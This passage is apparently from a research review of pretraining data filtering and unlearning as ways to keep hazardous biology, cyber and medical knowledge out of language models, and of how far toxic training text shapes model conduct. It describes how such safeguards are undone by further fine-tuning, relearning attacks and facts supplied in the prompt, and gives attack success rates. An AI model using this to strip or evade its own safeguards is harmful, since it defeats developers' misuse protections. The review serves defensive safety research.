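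The same calculation gives larger reductions for EleutherAI. On WMDP-Bio without the guessable questions, the model with the classifier in its final phase lost half of its advantage over chance, and 84 per cent when the options were scored separately. These larger reductions don't show that EleutherAI's classifier is better, because EleutherAI deliberately removed too much and tested only biology, whereas Chen and colleagues picked a threshold at which none of their measures of useful ability fell significantly. Those measures covered prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and chemistry and biology. Mathematics scores were noisy, and scores on harmless chemistry and biology fell most when the team filtered too aggressively.

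### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents also discards useful text. An article on growing vegetables without soil may contain one sentence about food-poisoning bacteria, and a document filter has to keep or remove the entire article. Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens, so that a model can learn from the rest of the article.

Researchers have tried two ways to filter individual hazardous tokens out of training. *Loss masking* leaves the tokens in the text but excludes them from the average prediction error that training lowers, so the model reads them without learning to predict them. This keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from reading the tokens. *Removal* also replaces each excluded token with a placeholder, which prevents the model from reading it but leaves gaps in the text.

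In these experiments, Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, and even a small model can learn some medicine. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, the most closely related subject. Medicine is a sensible substitute for testing how precisely a filter removes its target, but it is a vast and widely discussed subject, while dangerous knowledge is rarer and more specialised. That could make dangerous knowledge easier to remove, because fewer texts contain it, or harder, because a few missed texts might hold most of what matters.

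Labelled documents are easy to find, but labelled tokens are rare, so Rathi and Radford produced their own labels using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They found about 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Labelling a whole corpus this way would have taken far too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a small classifier on it.

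Researchers compared token filtering with document filtering by training models of 521 million parameters after removing between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

At 1.8 billion parameters, every filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Scores in unrelated subjects showed no noticeable loss, although token filtering lowered biology scores slightly. The methods differed more clearly when the models wrote their own answers to common health questions, where document filtering had a milder effect than token filtering. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the token-filtered models' answers as less correct than the unfiltered model's, by a factor of 10 according to the paper's text and up to 20 according to a figure caption.

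Many of the token-filtered models' answers were gibberish, such as a description of bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Others were fluent but false, such as the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. A developer who removes a subject that ordinary users ask about would therefore also have to teach the model to decline questions about it.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for token removal at 1.8 billion parameters, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The slowdown is the amount of computation the filtered model used, divided by the amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. They estimate the latter from the trend across unfiltered models of different sizes.

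Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to a model about 5.5 times smaller (5.5² ≈ 30), which means the document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 21 million parameters.

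The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any that Rathi and Radford trained. It is safer to read it as "several thousand". The figure also measures only the prediction of medical text. On the exams, both kinds of filtering left the models near chance, and the difference between the two methods was much smaller than one would expect from these two numbers. The slowdown also doesn't measure how much training it would take to restore the knowledge, since an attacker with the finished model would train it further instead of starting again.

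Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, because larger unfiltered models learned much more medicine than smaller ones, while larger filtered models learned only a little more. If this trend continued, filtering would work best on the models that pose the greatest risk. But the largest model in the study is tiny by current standards, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from examples in a prompt.

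### When the classifier is wrong

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. Moving the filter's threshold usually improves one and worsens the other.

EleutherAI's keyword list has very high recall but poor precision. In a test that included scientific papers and web pages, it flagged 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Precision on the real corpus must be lower, because over a third of the test documents were hazardous and the share on the web is far smaller. For another model, EleutherAI ran the classifier on everything the keyword list had flagged and removed only documents that scored above 0.5. This removed 0.94 per cent of the main corpus, compared with 8.42 per cent for the list alone. By the classifier's estimate, roughly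 nine in ten of the 35 million documents removed from the main models' training data were probably harmless.

The recall figure doesn't measure how many hazardous web pages use plainer words and get past the keyword list, because the team took the test's web pages from documents the list had already flagged. The list was almost certain to catch these pages. Adding 1,027 of them to the test raised recall from 98.02 to 98.21 per cent, exactly the increase expected if the list caught every one. The test does show that the list works on scientific papers and on papers that a model had rewritten in other forms.

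Chen and colleagues had a different problem with test documents, because high scores on them did not guarantee an effective filter. They ranked their classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored highest at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second at 0.94. The team then filtered the training data with the small model followed by Claude. This combination did worst of the three filters they tried, leaving the trained model slightly better at the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter.

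Chen and colleagues blame the test documents, which a language model wrote because no labelled ones were available. The harmful examples were answers to WMDP questions, and the harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. Telling two sets of tidy answers apart is much easier than judging the forum posts, manuals and half-relevant papers in a real corpus. Chen and colleagues also suspect that harm is too subtle to define in a prompt, and that a classifier learns it better from examples.

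How the team combined the classifiers may also have mattered. If Claude reviewed only what the first classifier had flagged, as the name "two-step" suggests, it could put documents back in the corpus but not remove more. That would explain a weaker filter, but not why the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one. That difference may just be noise. The team never tried Claude as the only filter, so the result doesn't show that Claude judges real documents worse than the small model does.

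A higher classifier score does not always mean better filtering. Rathi and Radford's document classifier had a higher F1 score than their token classifier (0.94 against 0.89), yet token filtering removed more of the forget domain. Classifying whole documents is an easier task, but even an accurate document filter can only keep or remove each document in full.

To see how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford added some deliberately. Their best token classifier agreed with the labels 89 per cent of the time. If a program flips each of its decisions with probability r, the error rate becomes

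1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r

so flipping one decision in ten raises it from 11 per cent to about 19. They found that even small increases made filtering much less effective when the error rate was low. Once the error rate was already high, further mistakes made little difference.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing far more text. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the forget domain but only part of everything else, and a large enough model can still learn the retain domain from what remains. Rathi and Radford found that this works, although models of a given size got worse at everything. The tradeoff is worse for developers using licensed text, which is already scarce.

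Low-quality labels are less of a problem for token filters than for document filters. When Rathi and Radford labelled whole documents or sentences and gave every token the label of its passage, the resulting classifier was only slightly worse. In another test, they trained a larger classifier on labels from a weak one. The token version outperformed the weak classifier, but the document version did worse than it. Token filtering could therefore help with subjects where expert labels are scarce. But all of these labels came originally from models much more capable than those whose training data was being filtered, and a frontier developer may have no stronger model to provide labels.

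### Filters in released models

Several large developers filter their pretraining data for harmful content. EleutherAI found that some, including OpenAI, had mentioned this publicly, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method or how they checked the result. Without a comparison model, an outsider can't tell whether such a filter had any effect.

The fullest public comparison from a commercial developer comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the skill to the mid-training data, a selection of text that developers use late in training, much like EleutherAI's final 50 billion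 tokens, and to the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which training reinforces a model's successful attempts. It removed the security-related material from both but kept general programming.

Moonshot appears to have filtered only the data used in later training stages. A Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), refers more broadly to the "training corpus", which could suggest that the company filtered everything. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", an earlier model whose main pretraining was already complete and presumably included security text. K3.1 Pro is therefore a weak test of what filtering a corpus from the start would achieve.

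*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from an unpublished in-house test in which the model must exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. The released version solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with the security material left in and 33.3 per cent for the older K3. Removing the material reduced the gain over K3 from 57.2 points to 47.7, or by about a sixth.

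Part of the reason may be that K3 had already learned about security in its main pretraining. But exploiting a flaw also depends heavily on reading and writing code well, an ability Moonshot wanted to preserve. A filter can target knowledge of a particular pathogen because that knowledge comes from a limited set of documents. Skill at exploiting flaws grows out of general programming, so a filter might do little against it even if the developer applied the filter from the start of training.

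Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that push the limits of hacking ability. By its own measurements, it stayed behind the best closed models. But Constantin reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so Moonshot's restraint would do little to hinder someone looking for an open model to attack software with.

Moonshot promised to publish the K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November 2026, but no independent test of them seems to have appeared by early December. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government testers, covered the earlier K3 and found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking. Testers with the K3.1 Pro weights could measure how well the model exploits software. To measure the filtering's effect, they would also need the version trained without it, which is not part of the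 release Moonshot announced.

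## Filtering before training compared with unlearning afterwards

Filtering only works before training, so developers who find a problem later must either retrain the model or alter it. Exact unlearning produces a model that matches one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Approximate unlearning alters the trained model until it behaves much like the retrained one would. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* and consider exact unlearning impractical for large language models.

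Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same text end with different parameters. The exact standard therefore requires only that any given set of parameters be as likely after unlearning as after retraining. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) state a related condition for a single fact. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the training text would have said so and the model would have learned that year instead. An unlearning method has removed the date only if the final parameters give no clue to which year the text contained. In symbols,

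I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the trained parameters, U the unlearning method, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Filtering meets the exact standard because the filtered model was trained without the data, but this holds only for the documents the filter removed. If a document it kept gives the same date, the model can still learn the date. Lee and colleagues note that unlearning began in privacy research, where the aim was to delete particular records. Safety researchers want to delete an ability, which may depend on documents nobody has listed, so a filter can meet the exact standard for the documents it removes and still leave the model with some of the ability.

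### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the corpus into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The deletion is exact because none of the other models were trained on that document.

With 20 equal shards, deleting one document costs a twentieth of a full retraining. Deleting a subject costs much more, because its documents are scattered. If k documents fall at random among S shards, the expected number of models to retrain is

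S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

If 100 documents are distributed at random across 20 shards, an average of 19.9 shards will contain at least one of them, so removing them all means retraining nearly every shard. Sharding is therefore better suited to a single takedown request than to removing hazardous material, unless the developer puts the hazardous text in its own shard beforehand, which requires the same labelling as a filter.

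Each model also learns from only a fraction of the text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in its tests of DEMix, an older design that gives each subject its own part of the network with no shared core. DEMix did badly when some subjects had much less text than others, because every part had to learn basic language separately.

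### How approximate methods work

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, divides the approximate methods into those that change the model's parameters and those that leave the parameters unchanged and intervene while the model runs. The second kind might alter the prompt or the model's activations, which are the numbers passed between its layers. These interventions preserve general ability but may leave the knowledge intact. They also offer little protection in an open-weight model, because users can run it without them.

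Methods that change the parameters usually need two sets of examples, one from the forget domain and one from the retain domain. Gradient difference is the simplest. Ordinary training lowers the model's prediction error L, and this method raises it on the forget examples while lowering it on the others, by minimising

−L_forget + α × L_retain

where α sets how much weight the retained material gets. Without the second term, the model can lose much of its general ability along with the target.

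A second method, maximum entropy, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all next tokens on forget-domain text. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the activations instead, pushing them in a random direction on forget-domain text and keeping them close to their original values on everything else. Circuit breaking, which EleutherAI used as its main comparison for filtering, similarly scrambles activations related to the target knowledge. EleutherAI also tested a version strengthened by latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the activations during training to make the safeguard robust to such disturbances.

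### Why suppressed knowledge returns

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when approximate unlearning succeeds completely by its own standard. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the difference almost disappeared. Judging by outputs alone, the bilingual model seemed to have lost its Korean.

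When the team trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned much faster than the English-only one. A model that started from random parameters and was trained to copy the formerly bilingual model's outputs learned about as slowly as the English-only model. The team found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the forget domain. The formerly bilingual model's parameters must have kept something useful for Korean that didn't show in its outputs. Training rewards a change in output, which a model can probably make by blocking access to its knowledge without removing it.

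Deeb and Roger had already found this in a larger model, Llama 3 8B. They applied several unlearning methods to sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't teach a model the year of another, so any recovery on the remaining fifth had to come from knowledge still in the parameters. Accuracy on that fifth returned to at least 88 per cent of its original level for every method that had left other abilities nearly intact. Accuracy includes lucky guesses, so the share of knowledge recovered was somewhat lower, but most of the knowledge was evidently still in the model.

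Deeb and Roger cite Łucki and colleagues, whose *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) found the same weakness with much less retraining. Cooper and colleagues warn policymakers in the title of another 2024 paper, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Deeb and Roger also caution that facts a model learns in a short extra round of training seem easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so experiments that plant facts and then unlearn them may overstate how well unlearning works.

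Researchers now design unlearning methods to resist relearning. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure how long a model takes to recover unlearned material and add noise to its parameters to lengthen that time. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models that had initially forgotten equally well and finds that its method consistently reduces how much they recover, though some of the knowledge still returns.

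### How much further training each protection withstands

EleutherAI measured tamper resistance by training its models on scientific papers about the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved on WMDP-Bio but remained well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps, so EleutherAI considers filtering more than ten times as tamper-resistant. Training on harmless encyclopedia text, which quickly disabled circuit breaking, left the filtered models' scores unchanged even after about 12,000 steps.

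Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a protected model of 1.8 billion parameters needed before it predicted such text as well as an unprotected one. Models protected by token removal needed 13 times as much text as those protected by RMU, compared with three times as much for loss masking and one and a half times for document filtering. The paper's headline figure of a tenfold advantage therefore applies only to token removal. Most developers who filter remove whole documents, for which this experiment suggests a much smaller advantage.

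The table gives the amounts from two other experiments. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They tested two filters, and the stricter one also took out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They compared both with gradient masking, which confines a subject to a few parameters that the developer later deletes. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medicine from a model of about one billion parameters. They also tested active suppression, which follows every fiftieth step of pretraining with one that makes the model worse at predicting some of the documents the filter removed.

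| Experiment | Protection | Subject text needed to catch up (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | RMU | 13 |
| | Filtering biology | 85 |
| | Filtering biology and related subjects | 92 |
| | Gradient masking | 92 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Document filtering | 0.10 |
| | Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 |
| | Token filtering | 0.23 |
| | Document filtering with active suppression | 2.09 |

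Document filtering resisted relearning for 85 million tokens in one experiment and 100,000 in the other. The choice of text probably explains the difference. Model size can't, since one model was only four times as large as the other. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia's biology articles, and the filtered model had to catch up by training on articles of the same kind. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on web pages, but used medical research papers for both the relearning and the test. Their unfiltered model had also had little training on how research papers are written, so a filtered model could close much of the gap just by learning that style.

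Roland and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their unfiltered models had already trained on the kind of specialist papers later used for relearning, and the filtered models were still behind them after training on half a million tokens of those papers. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, so for now comparing methods within one experiment is safer than quoting any single experiment's token count.

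Glarou and Jaggi also found that unlearning adds little to a filter, since RMU raised the amount of text needed by only half, while active suppression raised it about twentyfold. On medical exam questions, however, active suppression's lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end of their longest runs. Models treated with each method reached the unfiltered model's level after training on a small amount of text, which for active suppression was 0.01 per cent of the text used in pretraining.

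EleutherAI is similarly cautious about its own result. Its 305 million tokens are less than 0.06 per cent of the models' original training data, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. The team thinks suitable text would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and those are deliberately harmless. EleutherAI admits that nobody knows how the effort of assembling such text relates to how well a model learns from it.

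### Where post-training methods do better

On the standard multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, where lower scores are better, EleutherAI's models with circuit breaking scored lower than its filtered models. They also scored lower when the prompt included sixteen example questions with answers. The filtered models scored lower when the models had to rate each option without seeing the others, and when a program had optimised the prompts to draw out correct answers. Part of circuit breaking's advantage may come from the multiple-choice format, because circuit breaking disrupts the model as soon as the subject comes up, which hinders even the elimination of unlikely options.

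Filtering has a more serious weakness when the prompt contains the missing facts. EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the filtered subject, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had read the abstract. The filtered models did badly without the abstracts but well with them, so filtering gave no protection against a user or search tool that supplied the text. Filtered models with circuit breaking added failed to answer correctly even when the abstract was in the prompt.

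These questions show that a filtered model can still understand the subject once someone explains it. But they test reading more than the ability to use what was read, so they don't show how far the model could get with a project by working from retrieved papers.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best overall results of the defences the team tried, but none of them held when the team both trained the model further and supplied the facts in the prompt. Further training disables circuit breaking, and filtering alone does not stop the model from using facts in the prompt.

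Filtering can also make a post-training safeguard work better. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed declined new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with whole medical documents removed learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that a token-filtered model can easily distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, and that this is enough for it to refuse the right questions.

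### Keeping a subject in its own parameters

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the hazardous text in the corpus but controls which parameters training on it can change. The gradient is the list of adjustments that training would make to the parameters. In Shilov and colleagues' version, the developer reserves a small part of the network for the forget domain. When the model trains on text labelled as part of that domain, the training program cancels the adjustments to all the other parameters. On some of the remaining text, it switches the reserved part off so that the model learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

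The main attraction of gradient routing is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. When a filter misses a document, the model can learn from all of it. Under gradient routing, the labelled examples first make the reserved parameters good at the subject, and missed documents then mostly adjust those same parameters. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a bilingual model while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The final model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, equivalent to less than 1 per cent of the missed text. This share fell as the models grew, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

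Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once by giving virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language each a small removable module. One training run produced the equivalent of five filtered models, one with none of these subjects and four with one each. When they left half the text unlabelled, their model predicted the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training, while a filtered model predicted them about as well as an ordinary model does after 85 per cent.

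When the labels were complete, plain filtering did about as well as the modules. So did a simpler method, in which the team trained a model on filtered text and then taught it each subject through an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a developer can attach or leave off. Unlike the modules, the adapters interfered with one another when the team attached several at once.

A company could use either method to give biologists a model that knows virology and everyone else one that doesn't. It would have to delete the relevant modules before an open release, because switching a module back on fully restores its subject. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. They measured only how well the models predicted text, and nobody has yet tried gradient routing on a model large enough to show dangerous abilities.

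### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean also suggested a remedy. In distillation, a model starts from random parameters and learns only from another model's outputs, so it can't learn anything those outputs don't reveal. The team therefore used a standard method to make a model unlearn a subject, then distilled that model into a new one. The new model resisted relearning far better than the model it was distilled from, and in some cases almost as well as one trained on perfectly filtered text.

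Starting from random parameters costs a great deal, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and using distillation to repair it. They set the new parameters to

(1 − α) × θ + α × β × N

where θ stands for the unlearned model's parameters, N for random noise and β for its strength. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 only noise remains. Higher values of α gave more resistance but required a longer repair. At its strongest, the method matched retraining on filtered text while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

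That saving is probably overstated. The team counted training steps, but each distillation step requires running both the old model and the new one. By the usual rule of thumb, this adds about a third to the computation, which raises the figure from 60 to 80 per cent to roughly 80 to 107 per cent. The team also stopped the repair once the new model had regained 95 per cent of the old one's performance on the retained material. The method makes most sense for developers who already plan to distil a large model into a cheaper one, since the unlearning would be the only extra computation.

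The method also worked less well on a real model. When Lee and colleagues applied it to Google's Gemma 2 2B, scores on MMLU fell by about 5 per cent, and other unlearning methods offered a similar balance of resistance and retained ability. They attribute this to the short repair stage, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining. The quality of the unlearned model matters too. *DUET* (2026) reports that when gradient ascent had badly damaged a model's general ability, a copy distilled from that model inherited the damage and did not forget the target properly.

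### The price of finding a hazard late

The table compares what each approach requires of a developer. In the last column, "yes" means the developer can still apply the approach to a finished model.

| Approach | Computation | Works on a finished model? |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | under 1% on top of pretraining | No |
| Gradient masking | about 5–6% on top of pretraining | No |
| Active suppression | about one extra step in 50 | No |
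| Ordinary unlearning | very little | Yes |
| Unlearning, then distillation | 60–80% of the steps of a full retraining | Yes |

Filtering takes little computation if the developer knows the hazard in advance. If someone publishes a dangerous method after training has finished, the model won't have learned it. But if researchers realise that existing knowledge is more dangerous than they had thought, a developer who wants a model that was never trained on it has to start again. Retraining a model the size of Apertus would take roughly 280 times as much computation as one of EleutherAI's runs, or more than four million processor-hours at the same efficiency. Few developers would do that for each new hazard, so in practice they would use unlearning and accept that the result is fragile. Neither retraining nor unlearning changes the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

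Adding a subject to a model is easier than removing one. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering arises early in training, and inferred that a developer could train the missing material back in fairly efficiently. A company could therefore build its public model first and add the sensitive material to a restricted version. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding text late may not work as well as including it throughout training. If it does work, outsiders could try to add the same material, and the developer would be relying on them having less computing power and less suitable text.

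### A lead author's second thoughts

In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, co-lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, wrote that he feared the paper had "painted a too rosy picture" of filtering. The results hadn't changed, and the paper had already reported that filtering fails when the prompt supplies the missing facts, and that no defence withstood this combined with fine-tuning. He thought he should have presented these as the main findings, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do both.

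O'Brien also withdrew the paper's suggestion, made in a footnote, that a model with a search tool gives an attacker little extra help because the attacker could use the search tool directly. He now thinks he was generalising from the chatbots of mid-2025. He can write code himself, yet he gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an agent that finds and applies published papers could help someone who is able to read them. He thinks a robust safeguard would stop an open-weight model both from learning a dangerous subject and from reasoning about it when someone supplies the text, but developers don't yet know how to build one.

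Readers who replied mostly questioned whether anyone relied on filtering as heavily as O'Brien feared. One asked which companies treat it as a robust solution. Another argued that companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models, so the gap in protection matters little. O'Brien pointed to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose developer had removed security material from its later training data. He considered it a consequential model with a reassuring headline but only a modest reduction in ability. A third reader had instead become more hopeful about filtering.

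In an earlier exchange about closed models, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained in 2026 why the company had decided against filtering as its main protection against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific material had a fairly small effect, and Wei expected that a larger one would require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research. O'Brien replied that the account left out details needed to judge it, including which tests Anthropic used, how careful the filter was and whether the company had run the broader experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. In his own project, replacing the removed papers with harmless biology had prevented most of the damage to useful knowledge.

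Wei's account is compatible with the favourable results that Chen and colleagues published from Anthropic in 2025. Their filter removed a third of the models' advantage over guessing, which is a real effect but would leave a capable model with most of its knowledge.

One participant in that discussion argued that filtering is redundant because even a perfect filter leaves a model able to look things up. The developer would still need a safeguard to stop the model from using what it finds, and that safeguard would also stop it from using what it remembers. This argument is strong for a closed model, where the company can monitor every conversation, but much weaker for an open-weight model, which nobody monitors. Filtering can't stop an open-weight model from looking things up, but it survives further training better than post-training safeguards do.

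It is also unclear whether filtering protects larger models better. Roland and colleagues found that as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the missing subjects, and a fixed amount of relearning recovered less of the difference in the larger models. Glarou and Jaggi found that the relearning needed to catch up fell slightly, from 0.13 million tokens to 0.10 million, as their models grew ninefold. Rathi and Radford also found that larger filtered models needed less relearning relative to their original training. These results may differ because of the choice of relearning text, as with the amounts in the earlier table. Testing that would require models of several sizes to relearn from both kinds of text. The largest model in published comparisons of filtering and unlearning is still EleutherAI's, with 6.9 billion parameters.

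## Whether the choice of text changes a model's values and conduct

A model that knows no virology may still lie, insult people or help with a crime it does understand. These behaviors are matters of propensity (what a model tends to do) rather than knowledge. EleutherAI noticed that its success in filtering out biology seemed to conflict with two earlier studies, in which models trained on cleaner text were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers. It suggested that filtering can remove precise facts because they come from a small share of the documents in a corpus. On this account, rudeness or a willingness to attempt whatever a user asks requires no precise knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

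EleutherAI offers this as speculation, and the studies below support a weaker version. Filtering out bad text changes how a newly pretrained model behaves, but later training can easily reverse the change, and the filtering can make the model harder to correct.

### Abusive text

Early evidence comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), for which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. In one set of experiments, they scored web pages with Perspective, a tool that rates text for insults, profanity and threats, and removed every page above a chosen score. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least abuse but were also the worst at recognising it, even after fine-tuning on examples of the task.

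The strictest toxicity filter kept 61 per cent of the text and lowered scores on ordinary question-answering by an average of 2.7 per cent. The loss of text probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because a writing-quality filter that kept only 46 per cent raised the scores slightly. The models best at recognising abuse were trained on text from an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should leave toxic text in and deal with toxic output later.

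Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether methods for reducing toxicity after pretraining work better on a model that has seen more abuse. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering and preference training. Steering shifts a model's activations away from the direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Preference training uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable.

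The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one whose corpus was 10 per cent 4chan. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are collections of prompts that tend to draw out abusive text. Scores rate the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100. The last two columns show the error in predicting ordinary web text, which rises when a correction damages the model.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Error, clean | Error, 10% 4chan |
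|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite instructions in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
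| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model that had seen 4chan was more toxic than the clean model before any correction and less toxic after every correction. Its advantage was only about two points after fine-tuning on good answers, but 11 to 17 points after preference training. Comparing the models at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because steering raised its error more. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one raised the error to about the same level. At that level, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

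Li and colleagues think the cause lies in how a model stores concepts. It has more concepts than internal dimensions, so concepts have to share directions. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

which is 0 when the concept has a direction to itself and 1 when it coincides with another. In a toy model, a rare pattern became less entangled as the team gave the model more examples of it. If a model trained on clean text represents abuse in nearly the same direction as, say, informal speech, suppressing abuse also harms informal speech. The 4chan model did represent toxicity more distinctly, although simple classifiers reading its activations were only about one point more accurate on average.

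When 4chan text made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again. The evidence on deliberate attacks is thin. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46 per cent of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5 per cent against the model trained on some 4chan text, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections to test their willingness to help with harmful requests. Every model then had the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards almost none complied with harmful requests. Differences appeared when the team trained the models further on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety. The table shows how often harmful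 requests succeeded after this further training.

| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten versions of pages rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals based on pages rated 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Adding lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

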